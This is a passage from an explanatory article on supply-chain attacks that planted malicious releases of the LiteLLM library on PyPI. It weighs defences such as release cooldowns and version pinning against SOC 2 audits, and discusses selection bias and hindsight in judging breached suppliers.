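PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes a computer ignore any release less than, for example, three days old. PyPI or LiteLLM blocked all three malicious versions within hours, so a three-day wait would have protected users from them. A cooldown also delays urgent fixes, so PyPI advises users to let security updates through. Somebody still has to find the malware during the wait. Trend Micro recommends letting other people's systems test new releases first, which can't work if everyone waits. Cooldowns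 can still work reasonably well if researchers scan new releases in the meantime, and PyPI already has researchers who do this regularly.

The retailer could pin its version of LiteLLM and set a three-day cooldown on new releases in an afternoon. These steps would have protected it in both March and October, whatever LiteLLM's auditors had examined. Reading LiteLLM's SOC 2 report might have taken just as long. The retailer could have learned something from it about how the company manages access and incidents, but not that attackers had poisoned a scanner five days earlier.

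LiteLLM has continued to make repairs. Since mid-November it has signed releases without a stored signing key that a thief could copy. The security firm Trail of Bits has finished reviewing LiteLLM's code, and on 23 November LiteLLM said it would publish the resulting fixes over the next three to four weeks.

### The limits of choosing failures

A search for certified suppliers that were breached has the same limitation as IBM's 97% figure, because it leaves out every supplier that wasn't breached. Suppose there are 200 certified AI suppliers and 100 uncertified ones, and attackers breach four in each group. The certified suppliers are half as likely to be breached, at 2% against 4%, but the search still finds four breached suppliers with certificates. The two attacks on LiteLLM are therefore evidence that a company with a SOC 2 report can be breached, but not of how often this happens.

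LiteLLM is also an unusually attractive target, because its library is installed 15 to 20 million times a week and one malicious release can reach a huge number of computers. It published a detailed account of the second attack two days after it happened. A supplier that did not disclose its mistakes would be harder to include in any collection of cases, so it might look safer.

Hindsight affects the fourth question most. Almost every attack depends on several steps, and once an investigator has listed them, it is easy to name a simple measure that would have blocked one. The forgotten key was only one of thousands of things LiteLLM's engineers could have checked in May. A fairer test is whether a competent team would have prioritised the measure beforehand. The owner's token should have been a priority by that test, because anyone drawing a threat model of the Agent Platform should have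 asked what a thief could do with its credentials. It is less clear that a team should have expected a theft through its own security scanner.

Failed attacks leave far less to study. On 11 May, researchers discovered that attackers had poisoned more than 170 software packages, including one published by the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM connects its users to Mistral's models and could easily have been affected, but its engineers had written their own connection and never used the package. LiteLLM published a short notice telling users they did not need to do anything.
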